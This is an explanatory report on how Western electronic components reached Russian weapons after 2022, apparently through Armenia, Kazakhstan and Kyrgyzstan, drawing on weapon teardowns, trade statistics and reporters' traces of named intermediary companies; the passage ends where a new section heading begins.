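# How Western chips reached Russian weapons through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan: the investigations and their evidence

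## Western chips found in Russian weapons, 2022 to early 2023

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, investigators have taken apart missiles, drones and radios that Russian forces fired or left behind, and have found American, European and East Asian electronics throughout. *Silicon Lifeline*, an August 2022 report by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, concluded that decades of Russian military modernisation had depended on such parts. The United States and its allies had by then restricted the sale of these parts to Russia, so either Russian arms makers had bought them before the war or someone was still getting them into the country.

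One suspected route into Russia runs through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), a customs union with Russia and Belarus that began work in 2015. Its members charge a common tariff on goods from outside and have largely abolished customs checks between themselves. A trader who clears chips through customs in Almaty, Kazakhstan, can send them to Moscow by lorry without another customs declaration. Armenia, however, borders no other member, so its lorries have to cross Georgia.

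### The controls and the codes

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Washington started refusing licences for high-technology goods that would help the Russian military, and the EU banned sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Russian military buyers. Ordinary commercial chips stayed on sale. American law puts many of them in a catch-all class called EAR99. Exporters can ship these without a licence unless the destination is under embargo or the buyer or use is prohibited, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), by Hayes and Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones.

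In February and March 2022 the United States, the EU and the UK went much further and cut Russian buyers off from most advanced electronics. The American rules also covered many goods made abroad with American technology. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland promised similar controls. By the summer, according to Byrne and colleagues, the great majority of the parts they had found in weapons were restricted for export to Russia, especially to military buyers.

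Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan adopted no such controls. A company in Almaty could still legally buy most commercial chips. Reselling them to Russia broke American law, but by then the chips might have passed through two or three owners after the original sale.

Anyone tracing that trade has to work with HS codes, the international numbers customs officers use to classify goods. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and each country may add more. Code 8542 covers integrated circuits, and 854231, within it, covers processors and controllers. The international code gets no more specific than that and doesn't identify a chip's maker or model, so a chip for a missile can have the same code as one for a coffee machine.

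The sanctioning countries later used these codes to build the common high-priority list of goods they consider most important to Russian weapons production. The February 2024 version has 50 codes in four tiers, with integrated circuits in the top tier. Conflict Armament Research compared it with parts from the wreckage of a Russian cruise missile, a North Korean ballistic missile and Shahed-type attack drones, and fewer than one in ten of the parts fell outside the list.

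### From wreckage to part number

For teardowns, outside investigators rely on Ukrainian authorities, who recover the wreckage and let them see some of it. Captured radios may be whole, but an exploded missile leaves only some of its parts, so no component list for it is complete.

Investigators then have to open the electronics. In a 9M727, a ground-launched cruise missile, the RUSI team examined a radar-processing computer called Zarya, which its makers had sealed in a metal chassis with a braided gasket to protect it from shock and interference. Inside were circuit boards holding chips with printed markings. Investigators photograph the parts and copy down the markings they can read, typically a logo, a part number and a date code. The logo suggests the maker, and they look up the part number in the maker's published data to find the model and its function. Zarya's core processors were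 Texas Instruments signal processors from a family the company first released in 1983.

The date code shows when a part was made. A common format uses two digits for the year and two for the week, so 2302 would mean 9 to 15 January 2023. Conflict Armament Research dated a voltage converter from a Chinese company to that week. Investigators found it in an Iranian-made Shahed drone that Ukraine had recovered on 22 April, little more than three months after the part was made. The Zarya chips, by contrast, dated from 1988 to 1990.

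All of these readings can be wrong. Counterfeiters print well-known logos on other companies' chips, and Conflict Armament Research has confirmed with the real manufacturers that some of the parts it found were fake. Byrne and colleagues assumed that most of their parts were genuine. They were somewhat reassured by internal Russian government assessments they had seen, which stressed the same dependence on foreign manufacturers, and they suggested X-ray analysis as a further check. An American company's logo also doesn't show that a chip was made in the United States, since many chip companies only design their products and pay plants in other countries to make them.

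The bigger obstacle to tracing is that manufacturers make many of these parts by the million without individual serial numbers, so a part number and a date narrow the search to a batch at best. Conflict Armament Research therefore asks manufacturers where the goods went, and it sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025. Manufacturers often answered that no export control had covered the part when they sold it. One EU company, asked about a relay in a North Korean missile, also said it could not effectively track resales, especially online.

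### Twenty-seven systems, 450 foreign parts

RUSI's data covered 27 weapons, vehicles, radios and other systems that Russian forces had lost or used up by the end of June 2022, among them the Kh-101 and 9M727 cruise missiles, the Tor-M2 air-defence system and the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. Byrne and colleagues counted at least 450 different models of foreign component in them, and the number of individual pieces was much higher. At least 318 of the models came from US companies and 34 from Japanese companies, the next largest group. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments together accounted for nearly a quarter of the 450. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, gives the US count as 317, probably based on the first version of the study, in which RUSI had mistaken the American firm Gumstix for a German one.

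RUSI found that 81 of the components were on the US government's list of dual-use goods. Reuters' story on Western components in Russian weapons reported that more than 80 chips had been under US export controls since at least 2014. Some were specialised parts, and one analogue-to-digital converter in a jamming system belonged to a tightly defined high-performance class. But the list also covers any microcontroller that runs faster than 25 megahertz, which is why it includes several of the cheap controllers in Russian drones.

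Most of the 450 were ordinary parts. The most common were microprocessors, microcontrollers (small, complete computers on a single chip, like those that run washing machines) and programmable chips, whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. Amplifiers, oscillators and voltage regulators were also common. The Orlan-10 drone uses a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics for flight control, a satellite-navigation module from the Swiss firm u-blox, and a Japanese model-aircraft engine. None of these parts resembles the large processors that companies use to train AI models. KSE (2023), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics, lists similar parts for the Orlan-10, Lancet-3 and Shahed drones, such as processors, voltage regulators and transistors.

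Many of the parts cost a few dollars, and before the invasion a Russian company could have ordered them online. Because the parts are so ordinary, an importer in any country can have a legitimate civilian reason to want them, which made the later investigations hard. Their ordinariness also fed a popular story that Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for military parts, which the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, repeated at a Senate hearing in May 2022. According to Conflict Armament Research and Hayes, nobody has found evidence that directly supports the claim.

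### Old stock or new supply

Jack Watling of RUSI told the BBC, in *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*, that Russia would be unable to replace the weapons it had used up if the West could deny it these components. It was impossible to tell from the parts RUSI examined whether the West was denying them. The newer Western parts in a Kalibr cruise missile, for instance, seemed to date from 2018 and 2019. In September 2022, Conflict Armament Research's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* brought the total to more than 650 foreign component models from 144 makers. Many dated from after the first sanctions of 2014, and some from as late as 2021, still before the invasion. A Russian factory could have had all of them in stock by February 2022, without needing a route through Kazakhstan or anywhere else.

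Each Kh-101 missile carries a 13-digit code. The first three digits, 315, stand for the Raduga Design Bureau, which develops and makes the missile, and the next three stand for the version (FDD's Long War Journal, 2022). Conflict Armament Research also infers the production date from the code, roughly to the quarter. On 23 November 2022 Russia struck Kyiv and knocked out power and water. Two days later investigators examined the remains of two Kh-101s. *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (Conflict Armament Research, 2022) dates the production of one to between July and September 2022, and of the other to October or November. Kh-101s from earlier strikes that year had been three or four years old.

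So Russia was still building cruise missiles more than seven months into the controls, though the chips inside them may have been bought earlier. One researcher said in a press report carried by Mamul.am, an Armenian news site, that Russia had either found ways to buy semiconductors despite the sanctions or built up large stocks before the war. The short gap between production and launch suggests that finished missiles were scarce. Conflict Armament Research dated seven more Kh-101s in November 2023, and Russia had fired six of them within three months of production.

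A chip made after the invasion began can't have come from Russia's pre-war stockpile. Conflict Armament Research found such chips in March 2023 and published the discovery in April. Its index of dispatches, *Ukraine*, calls this the first discovery of post-invasion components in Russian weapon systems. The New York Times reported that month that Russia's pre-war stocks might be drying up, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia bypasses sanctions to import Western weapons technologies* (2023). Later wreckage has added more examples. In *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons*, Ukraine's sanctions envoy Vlasiuk describes a Lancet drone with about 50 foreign parts, several of them made after 2022.

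The April 2023 finding is small, but it shows that some supply route was working after the controls came in. The date code doesn't show where that route ran.

### The first supply traces

To trace how the chips reached Russia, investigators turned from wreckage to trade records. The RUSI team had already tried this in *Silicon Lifeline*, searching a commercial shipment database for 204 part numbers from its teardowns. It found 2,744 shipments to 286 Russian recipients. Some went to companies that had long supplied the military. Others were sent by Western firms to their own Russian subsidiaries, and Byrne and colleagues warned that a shipment of a matching model may still be for civilian use.

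They also showed an apparent transit route through Hong Kong. On 9 June 2021 an Indian company shipped Infineon-branded circuits to King-Pai Technology in Hong Kong. Later that month King-Pai sent goods with similar descriptions to several Russian companies that supplied the military. The matching descriptions and dates make it reasonable to infer that these were the same circuits, but they don't prove it. RUSI's list of the ten largest sources of Russia's semiconductor imports between 2017 and 2022 included China, Hong Kong, Malaysia and the United States, but no EAEU member.

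Those records mostly predate the war, but in December 2022 two linked investigations added wartime evidence. RUSI's *The Orlan Complex*, a joint project with Reuters and the Russian outlet iStories, started with one weapons maker, the Special Technology Centre in St Petersburg, which builds the Orlan-10. Companies closely associated with the Centre had sharply increased their imports of critical Western components since the invasion, which links the imports to weapons production more directly than general trade figures can.

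Reuters and RUSI investigated the whole trade. Reporters bought Russian customs records from three commercial providers and added up imports of computer and other electronic components between 1 April and 31 October 2022. They left out the first five weeks of the war to exclude goods already on their way. At least $2.6 billion of components entered Russia in those seven months, including at least $777 million of products from Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Infineon, all companies whose chips investigators had found in Russian weapons.

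The $777 million is the value of all imports of these five makers' products. Intel products account for at least $457 million of it. The records do not give the precise type of chip or what happened to it inside Russia, so nobody can work out from them how much of the total went into weapons.

On the routes the reporters were more specific:

| Country or territory | Company | Electronics shipped to Russia, according to customs records |
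|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Pixel Devices | at least $210 million, including $50 million of Intel and AMD products |
| Turkey | Azu International | at least $20 million |
| Estonia | Elmec Trade | at least $17 million |

Azu International entered Turkey's company register in March 2022 and began shipping American computer parts to Russia a week later. Its co-founder also ran a wholesaler in Germany that had sold to Russia before the war. He said it now sold to Turkey. At Pixel Devices' office in Hong Kong, a reporter found a small room with boxes stacked to the ceiling and no staff. The company replied that most of its employees worked remotely or in warehouses and that it did not sell to the military. Elmec was in Estonia, an EU member bound by the controls. Its manager said that the company complied with them and that most of the shipments were delayed orders from the year before.

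The chipmakers denied supplying Russia. Intel said it was taking the findings "very seriously" and required its distributors to follow export law. AMD and Infineon said they had told their distributors to stop sales to Russia, and Texas Instruments said it had shipped nothing there since the end of February. Analog Devices did not answer. These replies are compatible with the customs records. Conflict Armament Research has found no evidence that manufacturers exported missile or drone parts directly to Russia after the invasion. Its traces usually lead to a diversion later in the supply chain, often at a distributor.

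A US Commerce Department spokesperson said that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%, but Reuters, using different data, found that the declared value of Russia's semiconductor imports had risen sharply. Higher prices might explain part of the gap, since intermediaries' markups can make a smaller number of chips cost more in total.

Reuters also named China as a source, but its account does not mention Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. Russian importers could evidently buy on a large scale in 2022 without them. The omission is only weak evidence that the three countries played no part, because the reporters worked from Russian customs declarations. A chip that enters the Eurasian Economic Union through Kazakhstan is declared there, so Russian records would miss almost all of the trade along this route.

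### What a full trace has to prove

To show that Western chips reached a Russian weapon through Kyrgyzstan, for example, an investigator has to establish three separate facts: that the weapon contains a certain type of part, that parts of this type passed through Kyrgyzstan on their way to Russia, and that the particular consignment sent through Kyrgyzstan reached a weapons maker.

A teardown can show what types of parts are in a weapon, and sometimes when they were made, but not how they reached Russia. For example, a late-2022 date code on an STMicroelectronics chip from an Orlan-10 drone would show that the chip left its factory after the export controls began. The chip could still have come through Hong Kong, Istanbul, Tallinn or Bishkek. Finding the same model in Kyrgyz trade records would show that the route was open to such chips, but the chips in those records might have gone into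 Russian civilian equipment, such as lift controllers.

Even the best tracing tends to stop just short of the weapons maker. With a European manufacturer's full cooperation, Conflict Armament Research once traced two components from North Korean missiles to a distributor in Hong Kong and then to three Chinese wholesalers, the listed customers. One of the wholesalers had long-standing ties to North Korea. The paper trail ended with a last known owner in China, one step before the missile factory.

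## Trade statistics and the size of the route, late 2022 to 2024

Tracing one consignment, even completely, doesn't show how much trade a route carried. Russia stopped publishing import statistics after the sanctions began, so researchers who wanted totals had to use other sources. Some bought Russian customs records from data firms, as Reuters had done. Others used mirror statistics, estimating Russia's imports by adding up the exports to Russia that its trading partners reported.

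### What Russia's trading partners reported

David, Stewart and colleagues (2023) tracked exports to Russia in *Russia Shifting Import Sources Amid U.S. and Allied Export Restrictions*, a report for the Silverado Policy Accelerator, an American think tank. They used mirror statistics, in this case the export figures of 98 economies that had supplied 99% of exports to Russia in 2021. Exports to Russia collapsed in the spring of 2022 but were back at their typical pre-war level by September. In October, China sent Russia goods worth $7.4 billion, Kazakhstan and Turkey about $1.1 billion each, Kyrgyzstan about $400 million and Armenia about $300 million. The last four were all exporting far more to Russia than a year earlier. But these totals cover goods of every kind, including some that the countries made themselves.

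For integrated circuits (HS code 8542), David and colleagues had monthly figures from only 57 economies. They concluded that Russia was still getting chips, though far fewer than before the war, and mostly from China and Hong Kong. In November 2022, those two exported chips to Russia worth 55% of what all countries together had sent in a typical pre-war month. The researchers described the volume passing through other third countries as small.

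In the first ten months of the year, 96% of Armenia's chip exports went to Russia, according to a note to one of the researchers' charts. The November exports had not yet been broken down by destination, so the researchers used that share as grounds for assigning them all to Russia. The percentage doesn't show how many chips Armenia sent to Russia, or how many of the chips it imported stayed in the country.

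David and colleagues also listed the gaps in their data. A country that became an important supplier only after the invasion might be missing from the 98. Some economies published only total exports, with no breakdown by product. Several had not yet released their November figures, so the latest chip total was probably slightly too low.

According to a US Commerce Department document that The New York Times described in April 2023, Armenia imported 515% more chips from the United States in 2022 than in 2021 and 212% more from the EU, and sent 97% of them on to Russia. A 515% increase could take a country's imports from $1 million to $6.15 million or from $100 million to $615 million, but only the larger amount would matter much to Russia, which imports billions of dollars' worth of chips. In a country of about three million people, a few new wholesalers could produce such a jump. The 97%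 share is better evidence of re-export, because chips that went on to Russia can't have met new demand inside Armenia.

### Kazakhstan's chips in dollars

Kazakhstan's recorded chip imports rose from $35 million in 2021 to $75 million in 2022, and its recorded chip exports to Russia rose from $245,000 to $18 million. The increase in exports to Russia equaled about 44% of the increase in imports.

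The calculation doesn't prove that these were the same chips. Intermediaries add a margin when they resell, so the share by number of chips was probably lower than 44%. But some of the remaining $22 million may have crossed into Russia unrecorded, and the rest may have stayed in Kazakhstan or gone to other countries.

Kazakhstan's recorded chip exports to Russia grew more than seventyfold in a year, to $18 million, which equals about 0.75% of the $2.4 billion of semiconductors that Russia imported in 2022. The $2.4 billion figure comes from *Strengthening Sanctions to Stop Western Technology from Helping Russia's Military Industrial Complex* (Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues, 2023), a paper drawing on research at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE). The comparison is approximate, because the $2.4 billion covers 37 detailed customs codes, including those for integrated circuits, and comes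 from records that may leave out trade inside the Eurasian Economic Union. Kazakhstan's $18 million might therefore not be in the total, but adding it would barely change the result. Even if all $75 million of the chips that Kazakhstan recorded as imports had gone on to Russia, they would equal only about 3% of Russia's semiconductor imports.

That 3% still isn't a true ceiling. It leaves out any chips that exporters declared as bound for Kazakhstan but that never arrived there.

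### The Eurasian roundabout

In *The Eurasian roundabout* (2023), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov estimated both kinds of trade for all three countries. The economists, of Oxford University and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, used monthly export figures from January 2017 to December 2022, broken down by six-digit HS code. By the end of 2022, EU sanctions covered 2,182 of these codes fully or in part.

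Exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan might have risen for many reasons, so the economists compared exports before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods with other goods, and these three countries with the rest of the world. If EU exports of unsanctioned goods to Kyrgyzstan had doubled because people there were buying more, and exports of sanctioned goods had risen to 2.6 times their old level, the method would count only the 30% increase on top of the doubling. The regression's outcome is the logarithm of a product's exports to one destination in one month. Separate terms account for lasting differences between countries in demand for a product, worldwide changes in trade in that product, and changes in a country's overall demand.

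EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 30% more than exports of other goods. Direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by about 80% more. The two groups of goods had followed similar trends until February 2022. The gap in exports to the three countries opened in March, the month after the invasion, and widened until the end of the summer. Exports of dual-use technology and industrial goods from the three countries to Russia rose by an extra 90%. For American exports, the extra rise was only about 10% and was not always statistically significant.

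Between March and December 2022, exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, the UK and the United States to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by $4.3 billion. This offset less than 10% of the fall in the same exporters' direct sales to Russia, but the trade was very large for the intermediary countries. In Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, the additional imports from these exporters, including unsanctioned goods, were equivalent to 8–11% of GDP.

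For some products, the detour replaced a much larger share of the lost direct exports. Chupilkin and colleagues calculated a substitution ratio by dividing the rise in exports to the three countries by the fall in direct exports to Russia. It was above 50% for more than 230 product codes. EU and UK exports of portable computers to the three countries rose by $115 million while direct exports to Russia fell by $49 million, a ratio of well over 100%. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) added data for 2023 in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* and counted more than 450 such codes. Their examples are mostly consumer goods, such as cars, printers and porcelain tableware. None is an integrated circuit, so neither the 10% nor the 50% figure is an estimate for chips.

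Other suppliers seem to have filled more of the gap. Using Russian customs data and a hand-collected record of the sanctions, Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found that Russia's imports of the banned combinations of product and country (German bearings, for example) fell by 60%, while its imports of the same products from all countries together fell by only 31%.

### Goods that never arrived

Mirror statistics can also reveal false transit, in which a trader declares goods as bound for a third country by way of Russia but leaves them in Russia. If the declared destination is Kyrgyzstan, the sale appears in the exporting country's figures but not in Kyrgyzstan's import figures, because the goods never reach Kyrgyz customs. The two sets of figures never match perfectly even in honest trade, because goods take time to travel and importers include insurance and freight in the value while exporters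 don't. A sudden change in the gap is therefore better evidence of false transit than the gap itself.

From 2017 to 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan together reported about as many imports from the EU and the UK as the EU and the UK reported exporting to them. In 2022 the ratio of reported imports to reported exports fell by around 50 percentage points for sanctioned goods, and about $800 million of exports did not appear in the two countries' import records. For other goods the ratio fell by only about 15 points. In one category of vehicle parts, the two countries recorded 30% of what European exporters said they had sent.

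The economists lacked detailed Kazakh import data, but the overall ratio for Kazakhstan's trade with the EU fell from 92% to 74%, a gap of about $2 billion. In the latest version of their work, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov estimate that around half of the additional EU and UK exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023 vanished on the way. They still put the combined effect of vanished goods and ordinary re-export at less than 10% of the sanctions' impact.

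Much of the recorded trade between Europe and Central Asia may therefore have involved goods that never reached Central Asia. A reporter would not find these goods in an Almaty warehouse, and Kazakhstan's own import and export figures would not include them.

### Other reasons for the increase

Many people left Russia for neighbouring countries in 2022. Some set up businesses and needed equipment, which could explain part of the new demand. Chupilkin and colleagues doubted that migration explained most of it, because the newcomers amounted to less than a tenth of the local populations and had no obvious reason to prefer goods on the EU's sanctions list. Georgia received a similar wave of migrants but isn't in the customs union, and exports of sanctioned goods to Georgia did not rise faster than exports of other goods.

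Banking difficulties could also explain the trade, although the goods would still end up in Russia. Western banks had become wary of payments from Russian customers, so a European exporter could be paid more easily by a company in Bishkek, which could then collect the money from Moscow. Some Western firms had also left the Russian market by choice. Intermediaries might then resell products to Russia that no sanction covered, or that fell under a code the EU had only partly sanctioned. Six-digit codes can't distinguish these cases from illegal trade.

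Another limitation is that the $4.3 billion estimate covers only goods that left the EU, the UK or the United States. It would exclude an American company's chip made in Malaysia and sold to Kyrgyzstan through a Hong Kong dealer. Chupilkin and colleagues found that exports from China and Turkey to the three countries had also risen, but the figures don't show which of those goods carried Western brands.

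### What Russian customs records add

Shipment records can show the brand, the seller and the country of dispatch. Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components*, a KSE study published that June, used them to link components found in weapons to Russia's imports. They began with 1,057 foreign components from 155 companies, found in 58 pieces of Russian military equipment (compared with RUSI's 450 models from 27 systems). The researchers then looked up everything Russia imported from those companies in 2022, which fell under 1,185 customs codes, and checked each code to remove purely civilian goods. That left 385 ten-digit codes, which they called "critical components".

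This is a broad category, and Russia imported $26 billion of such goods in 2022, 16% less than in 2021. Products of the 155 companies themselves came to $2.9 billion. But semiconductor imports rose by 44% to $2.4 billion. In the last quarter of 2022, sellers in China and Hong Kong accounted for more than 87% of Russia's semiconductor imports, up from 33% in 2021. About 55% of the semiconductors bought from them had been made elsewhere.

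The rise seems to conflict with the mirror statistics, in which chip exports to Russia stayed well below their pre-war level. Different definitions probably explain little of the gap, because the two teams had similar totals for 2021, $1.6 billion for integrated circuits alone and $1.7 billion for KSE's wider group. More likely, the two kinds of records captured different things in 2022. The values that Russian importers declare include intermediaries' markups, and the mirror statistics leave out chips that exporters declared for another destination, either of which would make the Russian figure higher.

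Bilousova and colleagues also tracked products from twelve large companies, including Intel, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, from March to December 2022. Of about $1.7 billion in imports, 46% came from Hong Kong, 25% from mainland China and 8% from Turkey.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reached a similar result in April 2023. About 75% of the transactions in US-brand chips that its reporters found in Russian customs records came from Hong Kong or mainland China. Bilousova and colleagues restate this as 75% of US chips, but Nikkei counted transactions, which can differ greatly in size. Its reporters highlighted small, little-known traders, who attract less scrutiny than established distributors.

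By January 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them from US-based companies. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) measured Russia's imports of two groups of goods between January and October 2023. Imports of goods on the common high-priority list, which then had 45 six-digit codes, were worth $8.77 billion, including $2.06 billion of semiconductors. The monthly average for the listed goods as a whole was only 10% lower than before the sanctions. Imports of critical components, a revised set of 485 ten-digit codes, were worth $22.23 billion. The two groups overlap, so their values can't be added together.

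The researchers separated the place where a product's maker has its headquarters from the places where workers made it, a trader sold it and a carrier dispatched it. For high-priority goods, the share belonging to the sanctioning countries shrinks at each step: 43.9% by headquarters, 20.9% by manufacture, 9.7% by final seller and 4.8% by dispatch. This is why export figures from Europe and America capture so little of the trade in Western-brand electronics. Most of the final sales took place in China and Hong Kong:

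| Location | High-priority goods, by seller | High-priority goods, by dispatch | Critical components, by seller | Critical components, by dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 38.0% | 53.2% | 38.9% | 53.8% |
| Hong Kong | 30.9% | 22.7% | 18.1% | 12.9% |
| Turkey | 6.9% | 5.3% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.3% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| EAEU members | 2.0% | not listed | 2.5% | not listed |

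Bilousova and colleagues warn that the last row is too low, because their data don't include all trade between Russia and the other EAEU members. *Decision to leave*, a 2024 study by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, uses Russian import records that identify trademarks, but it covers only imports from outside the EAEU. A Kyrgyz company that sells chips to Moscow can appear in such records if it has the chips flown there directly from Hong Kong, but probably not if they clear customs in Bishkek first.

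Still, the known figures give some idea of how large any hidden sales would have to be. Sellers in the EAEU accounted for about $175 million of high-priority goods in those ten months, and sellers in Hong Kong for about $2.7 billion. EAEU sellers would have needed another $2.5 billion in unrecorded sales to match Hong Kong's. That is well over half of the $4.3 billion increase that Chupilkin and colleagues found over ten months of 2022, which includes cars and many other goods that aren't on the high-priority list. The $4.3 billion excludes goods from Asia, so the comparison makes such a flow unlikely but can't rule it out. Sellers in Turkey accounted for about $600 million. EAEU sellers could have matched that with about $430 million in unrecorded sales, which is much more plausible.

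## Reporters trace shipments through named companies, 2023

Trade totals can suggest that a country is passing chips on to Russia, but they can't show which companies are doing it or who buys from them. Two investigations in 2023 set out to name the companies. In May, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative newsrooms, published *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* (2023), produced with reporters from iStories. In June, the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) published an investigation that also covered Kyrgyzstan. Neither investigation names an Armenian company.

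### Joining the records

Both teams relied on shipment records. OCCRP's partners obtained Russian customs data, and RFE/RL used two commercial databases, ImportGenius and Sinoimex, along with records from C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington. Some entries didn't name one Kazakh exporter's Russian buyer or the makers of the chips that one Russian importer brought in.

The reporters took the companies' owners and founding dates from company registers, which showed that several of the intermediaries were founded in the first two months after the invasion. They used Russian procurement data and, in OCCRP's case, the companies' own transaction records to learn who the Russian importers' customers were. A leaked database of phone numbers showed that some pairs of supposedly separate companies shared a number.

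Ukrainian intelligence had given the EU a list of foreign parts found in Russian weapons, and an EU analysis matched those parts to customs codes. RFE/RL also had both documents, so reporters could search the shipment records for those codes and sometimes for the same type of chip. None of these sources shows a particular chip going from a Russian importer into a weapons factory, which is the last of the three links in a full trace.

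### 2,598 microchips

In January 2023 Elix-St, a company in Stuttgart, sent 2,598 microchips to Da Group 22 in Kazakhstan. That month, Da Group 22 sent the same number to Stek, an electronics trader whose registered address is a flat in central Moscow.

A Russian couple co-owns Elix-St, and the owner of Da Group 22, a Kazakh company founded in March 2022, appears to be their son. The couple also owns a Russian company that develops radar-absorbing materials and whose clients include several defence companies.

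German trade data show that the family's company Elix-St sold nearly $500,000 of electronic components to Russia between 2018 and 2021, and nothing to Kazakhstan. In 2022 and 2023 it sold nothing to Russia and sent hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of components to Da Group 22 in Kazakhstan, including products from Analog Devices, Infineon, Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics.

A law firm for Elix-St confirmed the sales but said the company had understood that the parts were "for dashcams". It said Elix-St had in some cases received end-user certificates, in which a buyer states what the goods are for. The firm also denied that the couple's son owned Da Group 22, and sent the reporters an outdated Kazakh record that listed another man. The current record lists the son as owner and director.

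The number 2,598 is unlikely to appear twice in a month by coincidence, especially between companies with these ties. The match is better evidence than RUSI's earlier one in Hong Kong, which rested on similar descriptions and close dates. It makes it very likely that the German chips reached Moscow, but OCCRP gives no part numbers for either shipment, so it doesn't show what kind of chips they were. Someone could still have wanted them for dashcams in Russia.

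Stek's customers make that less likely. Its website lists a developer of radio systems within the Russian space agency and a maker of power supplies for strategic missile and air-defence systems. According to its transaction records, most of its sales in 2022 went to one company, Set-1, which develops equipment for the Russian military and police. Russian forces use Set-1's remote-controlled robots to clear mines in occupied Ukraine. Set-1 also supplied electronics to the FSB security service, the Foreign Intelligence Service and Russia's proxies in Donetsk in 2022. Neither Stek nor Set-1 answered the reporters' questions.

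Those sales took place in 2022, but the 2,598 chips didn't reach Stek until January 2023. OCCRP therefore shows who Stek's main customer was in 2022, but not that Set-1 received these chips.

Another Moscow importer, Prime-Ek, bought $3.1 million of components from Kazakhstan in 2022 and 2023, including Texas Instruments and Analog Devices products. The customs data don't include the Kazakh sellers' names. Prime-Ek supplied another company, Prime, which has delivered components to subsidiaries of the state defence conglomerate Rostec. The two companies have offices in the same building and share a phone number.

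OCCRP also traced shipments of whole drones. Aspan Arba, a Kazakh company that began in April 2022, sent more than 500 drones that year to a Moscow dealer with the same owner. The dealer sold drones made by the Chinese company DJI to organisations that equip Russian troops. The final use of the drones is clearer than that of the chips, because these buyers openly raise money for the war. DJI said it had stopped all shipments to Russia in April 2022 and had not renewed its cooperation with Aspan Arba in 2023.

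Stek's imports from Kazakhstan came to $4.2 million over 2022 and early 2023, or $7.3 million together with Prime-Ek's. These sums are small compared with the shipments of Pixel Devices, the Hong Kong trader in Reuters' investigation, which sent at least $210 million of electronics to Russia in seven months.

### An amplifier and a tank sight

RM Design and Development, a company in Bishkek's free economic zone, was founded in March 2022. That May, it sent amplifiers from Analog Devices' AD822 series to Mikropribor, an equally new company in Izhevsk, a centre of the Russian arms industry. Ukraine had recovered an amplifier of the same series from an Aqueduct, a Russian tactical radio. Over the year, RM Design and Development sent Mikropribor more than 300 shipments of goods that the United States classed as high-priority because of their use in Russian weapons.

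Mikropribor's director is a karate coach. According to leaked Russian government records and her own Instagram posts, she has also worked for the Izhevsk Radio Plant, which supplies the Russian military. RFE/RL found no record of Mikropribor itself supplying the military and says it is not known whether the amplifiers in this shipment ended up in weapons. An associate of RM Design and Development's owner called the company a "small, nonpublic company" and declined to discuss its exports. The company's website went offline soon afterwards.

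The story opens with an armoured vehicle, photographed in Ukraine in April 2022, that carries the Aqueduct radio. The amplifiers left for Izhevsk about a month later, so they can't have been in the vehicle when it arrived. The case shows only that a Kyrgyz company was sending Russia the right type of part after the invasion.

EltexAlatau, in Almaty, made more than 100 shipments of dual-use electronics to Russia on a single day in December 2022. They included a type of Analog Devices transceiver (a chip that both sends and receives signals) that Ukraine had found in the gunner's sight of a T-72B3M tank. The Russian buyer's name isn't in the records. EltexAlatau shares a shareholder with Eltex, a Russian maker of telecommunications equipment, and another Eltex partner lists the Defence Ministry and the FSB as regular clients. But EltexAlatau has existed since 2011, and a telecommunications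 company also has civilian uses for transceivers. EltexAlatau didn't reply to RFE/RL.

These counts give little idea of how much was shipped. A "shipment" in a customs database can be one line on a form, covering five chips or five thousand, so more than 100 in a day may well be the contents of one lorry. RFE/RL gives no values for the consignments.

Elem Group, also in Almaty, began less than three weeks after the invasion. In the first half of 2023 it sent at least 300 shipments to Streloi E-Kommerts, a Russian company with which it shared a founder, and 273 of them were listed as containing high-priority goods. Streloi E-Kommerts had earlier supplied LEDs to a subsidiary of a Russian state technology company. Elem Group's new owner, a Kazakh lawyer, said he didn't believe the company was helping Russia evade sanctions and that its goods could be found "even in your lamp".

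In another case, Astaris, a company in Astana, sent dozens of shipments to a company in Smolensk between May and September 2022. The shipments covered seven of the nine categories of goods that Washington then called high-priority. RFE/RL could not link the Smolensk company to the Russian arms industry. The owner of Astaris said he "doesn't send anything to Russia", but the customs records contradict this.

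### Through Central Asia on paper

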